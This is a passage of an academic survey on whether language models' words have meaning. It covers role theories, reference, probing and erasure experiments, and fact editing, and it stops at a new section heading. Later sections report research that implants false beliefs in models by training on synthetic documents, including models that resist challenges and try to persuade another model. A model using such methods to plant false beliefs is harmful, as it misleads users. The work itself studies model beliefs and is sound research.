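Piantadosi and Hill thought existing experiments had given a partial answer. Models trained only on text had recovered much of the geometry of colour space, and needed only a few examples linking words to actual colours to line up the rest. Other researchers had matched words across languages without a dictionary by comparing how the words' vectors were arranged. Models also wrote coherent stories and answered factual questions, tasks that seem to require the right relations between concepts. The language models trained on the most text best accounted for people's brain activity.

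Later work has extended the findings about matching. Søgaard's *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (2025) cites similar arrangements across languages, across types of language model, and between language models and image models. But Gröger and colleagues' correction for network size is a reason for caution about the claim that larger models match people better, and Dujmović and colleagues' criticisms apply to comparisons with the brain.

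In older systems such as Word2vec, which give each word a single vector, adding the vectors for "king" and "woman" gives roughly the same result as adding those for "queen" and "man". Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, point out that modern language models give a word a different vector in each context, and that such arithmetic is less accurate with these vectors. Søgaard, however, cites experiments in which language models use simple vector arithmetic to relate words.

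Most of the early evidence also had a limitation, which Millière and Buckner illustrate with grammatical number. A probe may detect from a model's activations whether the subject of a sentence is singular, but the model might not use this information. When researchers erased the information in one experiment, the model became worse at choosing verbs that agreed with their subjects, which is much better evidence that the model uses it. A similar arrangement of vectors is evidence of what a model has learned, but an intervention is needed to show which relations affect its behavior.

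### Holism and truth conditions

Piantadosi and Hill accept the dependence between meanings that troubled Fodor. They write that when credit cards became a new form of payment, the meaning of "postage stamp" came "along for the ride". By the same reasoning, training a model on one more article about credit cards will change the meaning of "stamp" in that model, and perhaps of every word connected with stamps. Training can easily produce such changes because it adjusts weights that the model uses to process all its words.

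Piantadosi and Hill reply, in effect, that concepts gradually grow richer, as the concept of water did when people discovered that water is H₂O. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether a model means the same thing by "stamp" before and after an update. They also say that the discovery led people to revise what "water" refers to. It seems better to say, as Putnam did about kinetic energy, that people learned more about what they had been referring to all along. Piantadosi and Hill could say this if they held that conceptual role determines content, but they would then have to explain which differences in role leave content unchanged.

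Fodor and Lepore's argument against role theories relies on there being no distinction between analytic sentences and sentences such as "Brown cows are dangerous". Arai and Tsugawa think the objection loses much of its force for language models. They take it to require that distinction, and they point out that both kinds of sentence appear unlabelled in a model's training text. But if language models do treat both kinds alike, the problem is worse for anyone who explains meaning in these models by roles.

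Another difficulty is that a pattern of roles may not determine when a sentence is true because, as Newman pointed out, the same pattern can fit many different things. Søgaard answers that a language model's vectors have a fixed measure of distance, so matching them to anything else is not trivial. That does make accidental matches much less likely. But he also argues that if the models had learned only how words relate to one another, researchers could not have used such vectors to build bilingual dictionaries without any sample translations. This doesn't seem right, because if "dog" has the same place among English words as "Hund" has among German ones, a program can match them by those relations alone.

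Søgaard distinguishes weak reference, which is to another representation of the world, from strong reference, which is to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind. A match between words and pictures is an example of weak reference. If the octopus had the pictures, this match would help it find a coconut, but a theory of content would still have to explain what makes the pictures, or a network's vectors for them, represent coconuts.

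### Prediction, perception and action

Field defined a thought's conceptual role by how probable a thinker considers it on various suppositions. A language model also computes conditional probabilities, but they are probabilities of words. "Cheese" may be quite likely to follow "The moon is made of" because people often repeat the joke, even though hardly anyone believes it. So a model's next-word probabilities are not themselves degrees of confidence that the resulting sentence is true, and two sentences may be closely associated without either being a reason for the other.

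Søgaard thinks that models must go beyond association because they are too small to memorise their training text and have to guess what comes next. But a program that only counts which word most often follows which also has to guess. His example of two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door" is more useful. One has linked doors with slamming and the other has linked them with Benny, so only the first has learned something that resembles part of the role of "door". Looking at models' answers therefore can't settle whether they make inferences. Nor can the fact that they learned from statistics, since a network could learn to make inferences in order to predict text well.

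Block's theory raises a further objection, because he counted how perception leads to a symbol, and how the symbol leads to action, as part of its role. A model that only receives and produces text has neither perception nor action in any ordinary sense. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference and sensory experience as optional aspects of a concept's role, which may be reasonable for "justice" but is less so for "red".

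Many models of 2025 and 2026 accept photographs as well as text, and many can also operate other software. Typically, a network turns a photograph into vectors, which the language model processes together with the vectors for words. A coconut in front of a camera can then affect the text the model produces about coconuts. A model that controls a computer can delete a real file, whereas SHRDLU's blocks were simulated. If the model then checks the folder and corrects a mistake, its word "file" is linked to something like both perception and action. Tool use adds little for "coconut" unless the tool can physically handle coconuts, because a web search mostly returns more text.

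Block's requirement no longer rules out all language models, though it still rules out those that process only text. Image input does not solve the whole problem. The links to perception and action have to be part of how the model uses a word, and a model might name coconuts in photographs without this affecting its other uses of "coconut". Even when these uses are connected, the objections about holism remain, because adding perception and action to a word's role enlarges it without showing which parts of it matter.

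### Intentions and the word "and"

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that words have meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees a flying mammal, when everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. What she said seems false, so her word "bat" must have meant the animal, and her intention gave it that meaning. They extend the point from ambiguous words to all words, because any string of letters could belong to many possible languages.

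They do not require a speaker to plan her words consciously, only that her thought that a flying mammal is stuck in the window explains what she says. Piantadosi and Hill similarly hold that a model has one kind of intention if its words come from an internal representation of what they mean. Both sides could therefore agree on what a model would need, but they disagree about whether its internal states have any content.

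Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that "bat" has the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment is true only of the vector with which the word enters the network. Later layers revise that vector using the surrounding text, as Arai and Tsugawa illustrate with the "bank" of a river and a bank that lends money. In a model that can use only earlier words, the words before "bat" in Sita's sentence would not settle which kind she meant, but a preceding question about flying mammals could.

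Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that because models are trained to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs they have must be about tokens. Millière and Buckner call this kind of reasoning the redescription fallacy, since it treats a description of how a system was trained as a complete description of what it can do. These replies weaken the case against content in language models, but they don't establish that models have it. If a model has different vectors for two uses of "bat", it distinguishes those uses, but this doesn't show that either use is about animals.

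The most interesting part of their paper is about "and", which ought to be an easy case for a role theory because it does not refer to anything. Piantadosi and Hill explain such words by a technique from mathematical logic known as Church encoding, in which the parts of one system imitate the behaviour of another. Let TRUE be an operation that takes two items and returns the first, and let FALSE be an operation that returns the second. Then define

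AND(p, q) = the result of applying p to the items q and p, in that order

If p is TRUE, the result is q. If p is FALSE, the result is p, which is FALSE. These results match "and", although the operations only select one item from a pair. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that a network could learn to imitate logical words in a similar way without anyone building logic into it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model's "and" would be meaningless even if the model always obeyed the usual rules of inference for the word. These rules, they say, are only templates. A component of an electrical circuit can have the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of true and false sentences, but that does not make it express the concept of conjunction. In their view, the rules give "and" its meaning only if the sentences it joins can be true or false, and they think a model's sentences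 cannot be.

Structure alone does not determine what an operation means, as Church encoding shows. In this encoding, TRUE is the operation that returns the first of two items, and FALSE is the one that returns the second. If someone swaps these two labels, the operation that was AND now gives TRUE if p is TRUE and gives q if p is FALSE, which are the results for OR. The operation has not changed, and nothing in it makes one set of labels correct.

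The argument about "and" depends on the earlier conclusion that the model's other words have no content, so it cannot independently support that conclusion. The best reply to it is that "and" and the sentences it joins can acquire their contents together. If the model's sentences can be true or false, perhaps because its names refer to things, then on Peacocke's account "and" stands for whatever truth function makes the model's inferences preserve truth. Someone who relies on roles alone will find this reply harder to give. She has to explain why the inferences should preserve truth rather than falsehood, since the same rules preserve falsehood if the word means "or".

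### Reference inherited from speakers

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in much the same way as a person's often do. In an example adapted from theirs, a student who had never heard of Giuseppe Peano reads on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. But when she repeats the claim she is talking about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. This follows Saul Kripke's theory that a chain of uses connects a speaker to the original naming of a person or thing. The words in a model's training text also have a history of use, so Mandelkern and Linzen see no reason why the model's "Peano" should not refer to Peano.

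Kripke thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to give the name to her pet aardvark breaks the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that any such intention must be very undemanding, such as an intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that nobody has shown that models cannot have it. According to Millière and Buckner, Steffen Koch thinks that a model's design can take the place of this intention, because developers build models to continue the patterns of earlier use. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement and holds that mechanical repetition can pass on reference, citing cases of involuntary reference and children's use of language.

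Koch's proposal seems enough for many names, since Kripke's condition was meant to keep later uses in line with earlier ones. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a general readiness to follow a community does not settle which kind of bat someone means. They are right, but a model's context-dependent vectors might settle it if one vector connects with people's uses of "bat" for animals and another with their uses of it for sports equipment.

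Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, give the fullest defence of externalism, the view that content depends at least partly on things outside the system. They imagine a bank refusing a woman a mortgage because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. She asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections, which doesn't answer her question. It then tells her that programmers trained the network on past decisions by human credit assessors, and that with other training data it might have learned to guess people's favourite films.

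Cappelen and Dever conclude that such a system's content is a matter of "environmental and sociological detail", not of programming. The example doesn't quite establish this, because different training would also have produced different connections. They briefly describe a better case, in which two people have the same internal organisation but live among different clear liquids, and so have beliefs about different liquids. They also think that existing externalist theories are too closely modelled on people. They replace the speaker's intention to refer with the proposal that a system can denote the dominant causal source of a body of information in its training.

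Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, because millions of people are called Muhammad, a model's uses of the name might have no dominant source, or might all refer to the famous boxer, even when the model is telling some other Muhammad his credit score. But a model's representation of the name depends on the context, which makes the problem less serious than it would be if the model had only one representation. An externalist could say that the relevant information is what the model uses on a given occasion, although she would then have to look inside the model as well as at its history.

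Søgaard finds externalism too permissive, because a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would still be causally connected to everything its training text was about. Externalists can answer that a model could refer to things without understanding them, as the student refers to Peano despite being ignorant about him. But they still need a further condition for reference, since most effects do not refer to their causes.

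These theories avoid holism because the chain from "Peano" back to Peano does not go through the model's beliefs about arithmetic, so an update that changes those beliefs need not change whom the name refers to. But the theories explain little about how the model uses the name. A model that has information about Peano's work and one that has only the student's false sentence refer to him equally well. The theories also apply more naturally to names and words like "gold" than to "unless", and they require the model's words to stay connected to a community that uses them.

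### Copying and new names

Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, defend the more modest view that a model need not itself refer to anything. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare because the biography's author was writing about him, although the photocopier has no beliefs or intentions. Perhaps a model's words are also meaningful only because people's words are. A difficulty for this view is that models often produce sentences that nobody has written before.

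Lederman and Mahowald start with a program that copies one word at a time, at random, from human text. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program happened to produce a sensible sentence, the sentence as a whole would be no more meaningful than sand that the wind had blown into the shape of writing. They then describe a program that takes "Shakespeare was born in 1564" and replaces the name with "Plato". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a sentence that a person wrote. Language models preserve a more general property, which Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility. A text is intelligible if someone could understand it by following the conventions of English. Models trained on intelligible text produce more of it, but would produce gibberish if they were trained on gibberish.

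Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond to statistical patterns, not to intelligibility. They describe a language with the same grammar as English but a completely different interpretation, whose speakers happen to produce exactly the same strings as English speakers. A model trained on those strings would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. But a photocopier would also make the same marks in both cases, and they accept that photocopies have meaning. Moreover, the text in their example is still intelligible to the people who wrote it. The example shows that the weights do not determine the interpretation, which Lederman and Mahowald can accept, since on their view the interpretation comes from the human text.

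Their own objection to the view, that models seem able to refer to things with names they invent, is harder to answer. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person and describe the person's life. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but nobody had used it for him in the training text. A model can also draw a picture with keyboard characters and name its parts, which did not exist before the model drew them.

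"Marion Starlight" could be short for a description whose words have inherited their meanings, as Lewis's detective uses "X" for whoever did certain things. But something must make the name an abbreviation, and a system without intentions cannot decide to use it as one. Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the intentions of developers, users or readers could do this, and find difficulties with each. For example, if a random process happened to produce the same request, the model's answer would apparently still refer to Robespierre, even though no user had intended anything. They think the simplest solution would be for models to have intentions of their own, provided that a system has intentions whenever attributing them explains its behaviour well enough.

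The view that a model's meanings are copied from human ones is neutral about holism. If a person's word "squirrel" means what it does regardless of her other beliefs, a copy of the word can keep that meaning however often the model is updated, but if the original's meaning is holistic, the copy's is too. A general theory of content must still explain how human words get their meanings.

### Functions acquired in training

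Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière think that a model's internal states can themselves be about the world if training has given them the right function. Their idea is close to Dretske's view that a state that has acquired the function of carrying some information is wrong when it fails to carry it. Millière and Buckner explain that the system must also use the information. A model's states can carry information about the world because people who encountered the world wrote its training text. But predicting the next token seems to select states for keeping track of words. Mollo and Millière therefore look for the right function in later training, in which people's judgements help shape the model's answers.

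In the usual method, raters compare two answers to a request x. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r by reducing the average value of

−ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

This quantity is about 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point more than the other, and about 1.31 if it scores one point less. The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If raters prefer correct answers about rain, this training could select for states that track facts about rain.

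Dretske's problem about training arises again here. The formula includes the raters' preferences but not whether an answer is true, so it fits both the function of producing correct answers and that of producing answers that look right to raters. Raters who check the facts reduce the difference between the two, but they can't remove it if some mistakes fool all of them.

Lederman and Mahowald object that models without this later training also produce text that seems meaningful, and could probably invent new names. Søgaard adds the case of a model that already performs so well that feedback changes none of its weights. He calls it absurd that, on the theories he is criticising, this model could refer to things after feedback that it could not refer to before, and that two identical files on a website could differ in the same way.

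Any externalist has to accept the odd result that identical systems can differ in reference. A perfect forgery of a banknote is not money, because of where it came from. Søgaard's case is more effective against the claim that feedback is the crucial step, since it is hard to see how feedback could give a state a new function without changing anything. Mollo and Millière's theory avoids holism, because a state can have its function whatever the functions of the others. But the theory makes content depend on details of a model's history, and it may imply that models that have learned only to predict text have no contents about the world.

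### Brandom's norms and human feedback

Arai and Tsugawa propose that Brandom's inferentialism suits language models better than theories that begin with reference. They emphasise what Sellars called material inference, such as the step from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit". A model learns to make this step from the way people use the words, without anyone programming in the rule "all apples are fruit". Arai and Tsugawa compare this with Brandom's view that people make such inferences without first supplying a general premise.

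Arai and Tsugawa also find a counterpart to Brandom's social norms. When raters reject an answer, they treat it as something the model ought not to have said, and later training makes similar answers less likely. Arai and Tsugawa conclude that truth, for a conversational model, is best understood as a kind of agreement between the model and the people it interacts with. They argue that a model has no independent access to the facts. If someone replaced every "Apples are red" in its training text with "Apples are rainbow-coloured", the model would probably say that apples are rainbow-coloured.

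That example doesn't show that the model represents nothing. A child whose parents had always told her the same falsehood about apples might believe it, and her false belief would still be about apples. Treating truth as agreement makes it harder to explain what would be wrong with the model's statement if its raters had been misled too. Brandom distinguishes what people accept from what is correct to avoid this problem, but the distinction disappears if correctness is whatever earns a high reward.

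Brandom also requires speakers to keep track of one another's commitments. Rating a model's answers doesn't show that the model holds others to a standard, only that it is held to one itself. A model that remembers a user's claims and objects to a contradiction comes closer to meeting Brandom's requirement, and some developers already use models to evaluate other models' answers. Arai and Tsugawa acknowledge that it remains open whether models reason with concepts in Brandom's sense, and that his theory concerns separate propositions while models process continuous vectors. They add that models trained only on text fit a version of inferentialism that Brandom rejected, in which perception contributes nothing to meaning, but that models with image input could fit his own. Their proposal helps explain how feedback shapes what a model says, but it does little to solve the problem of holism because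 each new round of feedback may change which inferences count as correct.

### Søgaard's positions

Søgaard sorts the debate by whether each side thinks models have inferential semantics, which concerns relations between pieces of text, and referential semantics, which concerns relations between text and the world.

| Position | Defenders Søgaard names include |
|---|---|
| Models have syntax but no semantics | Searle, Bender and Koller |
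| Models have inferential semantics only | Rapaport, Piantadosi and Hill |
| Models also refer, because their internal structure matches the world's | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Models also refer, because they belong to chains of communication | Cappelen and Dever, Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, Lederman and Mahowald |
| Only chatbots trained with human feedback also refer | Mollo and Millière |

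The table simplifies some views. Piantadosi and Hill allow reference to be part of some concepts' roles, and Lederman and Mahowald are concerned more with whether a model's text has meaning than with whether the model understands it. Søgaard suspects that people who say models have only syntax would, if pressed, grant them inferential semantics. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would not, since they deny meaning even to a model's "and". At the other extreme, Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, argues that a computer needs some minimal semantic content just to identify a symbol and its position among others. By that standard, a drinks machine that distinguishes nickels from dimes might have such content too, so the argument does not answer Bender and Koller.

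Søgaard prefers a combination in which both internal structure and outside connections can give words their reference. He suggests that colour words depend more on structure, and proper names more on chains of communication. This seems sensible, because no single theory in the table deals equally well with "red", "Peano" and "and". But the combination is still holistic about words whose reference depends on their position among other words. An update that leaves the reference of "Peano" alone may change what these words refer to if enough positions change. Søgaard would need to say how much the structure can change before "red" stops referring to red.

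## Experiments on inferential roles inside language models, 2022–2026

Researchers can partly test whether changing one part of a language model affects the rest by altering its internal states or stored facts and seeing what else changes. These experiments reveal what roles the model's states have, whereas philosophers writing about people mostly had to imagine such roles. The experiments do not show what the model's word "red" refers to.

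### Testing for a representation of number

An English sentence that begins "The keys to the cabinet" needs a plural verb such as "are", because its subject is "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" is nearer to the verb. A language model that reliably gets this right might have an internal state that represents the subject as plural. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three criteria for such a claim. The model's activation vectors must carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the model must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for a vector to misrepresent this. Many philosophers of cognitive science endorse similar criteria, and Harding adds an experiment to test each one.

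To test for information, a researcher runs many sentences through the model, records the activation vector that each one produces at some layer, and labels each subject singular or plural. She trains a probe on some of these pairs and tries it on the rest. If Z is the subject's number and h is the activation vector, the information that the vectors carry about number is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

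where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the number before anyone looks at the vector, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's expected loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the truth, cannot be lower than the remaining uncertainty. So if half the subjects are plural, which makes H(Z) one bit, a probe with an expected loss of 0.2 bits shows that the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits.

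A probe can succeed even if the model does not use this information. Activation vectors preserve most of the input, so a powerful enough probe could learn to compute the number from them when the model never does. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and check that a probe of the same design cannot learn randomly shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising them.

For the second criterion, Harding proposes making the information harder to extract and checking whether the model's answers get worse in the expected way. Her example uses BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. In "The man with the children ___ at us", BERT gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". If it uses information about number to do this, removing that information should make the two words about equally likely. A referee of Harding's paper suggested comparing two possible results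 for a model that gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If both go to 50 per cent after the intervention, the model was probably using the information. If it instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, its answer may be wrong, but it still distinguishes singular from plural, and the intervention has damaged something else.

One way to remove the information is to find the direction w along which a linear probe separates singular from plural, and subtract that part of the vector:

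h′ = h − ((w · h) / (w · w)) w

Now w · h′ = 0, so the probe can do no better than guess. The researcher trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe succeeds. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used this technique on BERT in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, which reports the experiment that Millière and Buckner cite. They found that BERT relies on a linear encoding of number that is separate for nouns and verbs, and they identified the layers in which the information passes from a noun to its verb.

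Removing one piece of information can accidentally remove another. Suppose an activation vector is (3, −1). One probe uses the first entry to classify whether the subject is singular or plural, and a second uses the sum of the two entries to classify whether the subject is alive. Erasing the first entry leaves (0, −1), which changes the sum from 2 to −1 and flips the second probe's output. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give nearly the same results before and after. Researchers can't check every property, but they can test those likely to be affected and compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size. Erasure can also remove too little, since non-linear probes can sometimes still find the information it was supposed to remove.

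The third criterion concerns errors. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" may have represented the subject as singular, or it may have represented the subject correctly and made the error later. Harding's example is a model that misclassifies "waltzes" as a verb in "John danced waltzes across the room", but her test applies equally to number. The researcher changes the vector until probes classify the subject as plural, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. If "are" then becomes more likely, the original vector misrepresented the subject's number. It would be easier to copy in the vector from a similar plural-subject sentence that the model completed correctly, but this assumes that the model represented number correctly in that sentence, which is the kind of claim the test is meant to establish.

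Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is necessary. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out on the ground that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. A model can represent a subject's number correctly and still choose the wrong verb. But a theory of content has to allow for mistakes, and Dretske's notion of information does not, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out. Probes measure a looser connection, in which a vector can belong to a pattern that usually goes with plural subjects even when the current subject is singular.

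### Which content the vector has

Harding says that her criteria do little to settle which content a state has. Even for number, the vector might represent that the subject is grammatically plural, that the verb should be plural, or that the sentence is about more than one thing. Well-chosen examples can separate some of these. "Scissors" is grammatically plural but can refer to a single object, while "furniture" is singular and usually refers to several. In "The keys vanished" the subject is plural, but the verb would have the same form with a singular subject. BERT's separate encodings for nouns and verbs suggest that it distinguishes the first two possibilities to some extent. Harding accepts that if no intervention could change the information about one property without changing the information about the other, there might be no fact about which property the vector represents.

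Harding's test for errors also depends on what the researcher takes the task to be. If the task is to write correct English, "The keys to the cabinet is" contains a mistake, but a model imitating a learner's essay might be right to produce it. Harding stipulates the task to avoid the dispute about whether models refer to anything. That is sensible for grammatical number, which is a property of the text. Showing that a vector represents keys, rather than the word "keys", would also require a theory of reference.

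These experiments try to change one piece of information and leave the others alone by changing only the vector that the model produces for one sentence. The weights, which determine how the model responds to any such vector, stay the same. An atomist might count the experiments as evidence against holism, but a holist can reply that the vector's content depends on the weights. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers 2025) distinguishes standing beliefs from judgements. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, but judges it only when the thought is active. In a network, the weights would encode the standing belief and the activations would encode the judgement. The instability objection is mainly about what happens to a thinker's other standing beliefs when one of them changes, so testing it on a language model requires changing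 the weights.

### Editing one fact

By 2023 engineers had several methods for altering a single fact in a model's weights, and they usually tested whether the model repeated the new fact and whether unrelated facts stayed the same. In "Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models", Roi Cohen and colleagues argued that these tests were not enough. If an edit adds the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also output that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. They assembled about 5,000 edits with such consequences and found that the leading methods did not change the model's related answers consistently. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without altering any weights, worked better.

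In the same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described an even simpler failure in "The Reversal Curse". They trained versions of GPT-3 and Llama on invented facts such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". The models could not then say who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, and gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. In a test on real celebrities, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. For instance, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but could not name her son.

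*Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks* (Shea 2021), which is about networks in general and predates these results, suggests one possible explanation. It describes a basic network as having learned many separate dispositions to produce particular outputs from particular inputs. To a first approximation, the right response to one kind of input is no guide to the right response to another. If a language model stores facts this way, learning to answer "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" to a question about Tom Cruise will not help it answer "Tom Cruise" to a question about her.

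This cannot be the whole explanation, because Berglund's models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt. A model that can do this has the connection between "mother" and "son" that a role theorist would look for. It seems to have trouble retrieving what it has stored, which is different from meaning something odd by "mother". Andrew Lampinen and colleagues confirmed in 2025 that models often draw inferences more flexibly from text in the prompt than from training text. They also found that models sometimes learned to reverse facts that belonged to a larger body of connected knowledge, and that adding worked-out inferences to the training text improved the results of training.

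These failures are nearly the opposite of what worried Fodor. He thought that on a role theory every new belief would change the content of all the others, but here a new belief left even its obvious consequences unchanged. Both can happen at once, because training may slightly alter the probability of almost any sentence and still not produce the one inference a person would expect. A holist who says that any difference in role is a difference in content must count all these small alterations as changes in content, even though they hardly affect what the model says.

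### Implanting a fact with documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that models connect a new fact with others much better if they learn it from varied documents. For each of 24 false claims, they prepared several paragraphs describing a world where the claim was true, with background and likely consequences. They then tried three ways of getting Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available Meta model, to accept each claim.

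Slocum and colleagues used three methods to implant a false claim in a language model. The first was a prompt, the most effective of twenty that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, which directly alters the weights linking a subject to what the model says about it. For the third, a language model wrote articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the claim for granted. The researchers put a marker at the start of each synthetic document and trained Llama on 40,000 of them and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false claim in answers to unrelated questions.

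One of the false claims was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model applied it, Slocum and colleagues gave it tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, drafting safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. None of the tasks mentioned the temperature for cakes, but the answers should differ if the model applied the claim. Another model classified each answer as fitting the false claim or the truth, and the researchers excluded unclear cases. Prompting and document training both affected the answers, except on the most obviously false claims in practical tasks. AlphaEdit often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others.

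Prompting did much worse when the model was challenged. Slocum and colleagues told it that it had recently learned something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find errors in a passage that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Letting a second model, Qwen3-32B, reason for longer made little difference, though Slocum and colleagues tested only up to about 1,200 tokens because it began to repeat itself beyond that.

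They also used a probe trained to distinguish true from false general knowledge. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts those claims replaced as false, whether the claims came from prompts or documents. When questioned, however, the prompted models gave up claims that the probe had classified as true, so different tests of a state's role can disagree.

In a stricter test on a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false claims and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics on which they implanted nothing. They trained each probe to tell true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, then tested it on the remaining one. The table gives the results for claims implanted with documents.

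| Kind of false claim | Example | Did the probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier events | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Two out of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

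The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of this, so detection does not show that the model disbelieved a claim. But the last kind of claim also produced odd behaviour. One model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet identified the law as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage about it. The claim's role evidently depended on the kind of question the model was answering.

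This result may only partly overturn the pessimistic results of 2023. Slocum and colleagues found that the variety of the documents was a main reason the training succeeded, and that training on paraphrases of the description worked less well. The model that wrote the documents had already been given some of the claim's consequences and could have worked out more, so some of what looks like inference by the trained model may be recall of inferences in its training text. Recall seems unlikely to explain everything, because belief in the inverse cube law even affected a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence that models can acquire a well-connected belief from well-connected text than that they make the connections themselves.

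*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tests a way to get the benefits of document training without retraining a model for every new claim. Each training document comes with a prompt that states the claim, so that the model learns to treat any claim stated in this form as true. The training set has 200 to 500 documents per claim, while the comparison models, each trained on a single claim, had 10,000. The method worked better than only prompting the original model, but the belief did not last through several turns of argument.

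### What else ought to change?

Slocum and colleagues' tests require a judgement about what follows from a claim. In one case they mention, it is unclear whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of the year or whether something else would keep it the same.

Under the real inverse square law, a planet's orbital period grows with its distance from the Sun raised to the power 1.5. Under an inverse cube law, assuming circular orbits, it would grow with the square of the distance. If the strength of gravity were adjusted to keep the Earth's year the same, Mars, which is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun, would take about 2.3 of our years to orbit instead of 1.9. Adjusting it to suit Mars would change the Earth's year. Worse, the orbits would be unstable, and a slight nudge would send a planet spiralling into the Sun or drifting away. So a model that accepts the law has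 to either give up much of astronomy or suppose that some other force holds the planets in place, and the law alone does not determine which. The detailed descriptions that Slocum and colleagues wrote for their claims partly solve this problem by specifying how the rest of the world is supposed to fit.

This is Duhem's point about testing hypotheses, and it applies to much simpler edits. Suppose a model learns that Jack is Johnny's son. It surely ought to conclude that Johnny has a child, but it ought to conclude that Jack is Lily-Rose's brother only if it still believes that Lily-Rose is Johnny's daughter. It could consistently give up that belief instead, though a benchmark would count this as a mistake. It might also infer that Jack and Lily-Rose probably grew up together, but few people would insist on that. A principled line between truths of meaning and truths of fact would at least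 allow a benchmark to separate the consequences that follow from the meanings of the words from those that depend on the model's other beliefs. Without one, the benchmark's writers have to decide which changes to demand.

In "Fundamental Problems With Model Editing" (2024), Peter Hase and colleagues pointed out that editing a model's facts is a form of belief revision, which philosophers have studied for decades without agreeing on how it should work. They listed twelve open problems, including how to trace the remote consequences of an edit and how to label cases in which one fact only makes another more probable. They also asked whether language models have the kind of beliefs that can be edited.

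Their own test avoids some of these difficulties by using a partly artificial collection of facts, based on the database Wikidata, for which they could calculate how an ideal reasoner would revise each probability. This standard is exact, but it depends on the reasoner's initial probabilities. Like the householder and her neighbour, two models with different training could draw different conclusions from the same edit without either reasoning badly. A fair test would have to account for what each model believed beforehand, and finding that out would require testing many of its other beliefs.

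A researcher can record what changes without deciding what ought to change. That is enough for a theorist such as Block or Harman, for whom role consists in the transitions a thinker is actually disposed to make, but not for Brandom, who ties content to correct inferences. Even a complete record, however, would not show which changes were changes of meaning. If a model starts to say that cakes bake at 450°F, it may have acquired a false belief about cakes, or it may have begun to use "cake" for pizza. The first explanation is much better if the model still lists flour, sugar and eggs as the ingredients. People settle such questions about one another in the same way, and the method works because most of the model's other answers have stayed the same. It does not require a fixed list of sentences about cakes that the model must accept, but someone still has to decide how many answers must change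 before the word counts as having changed its meaning.

### Replacing a concept during a calculation

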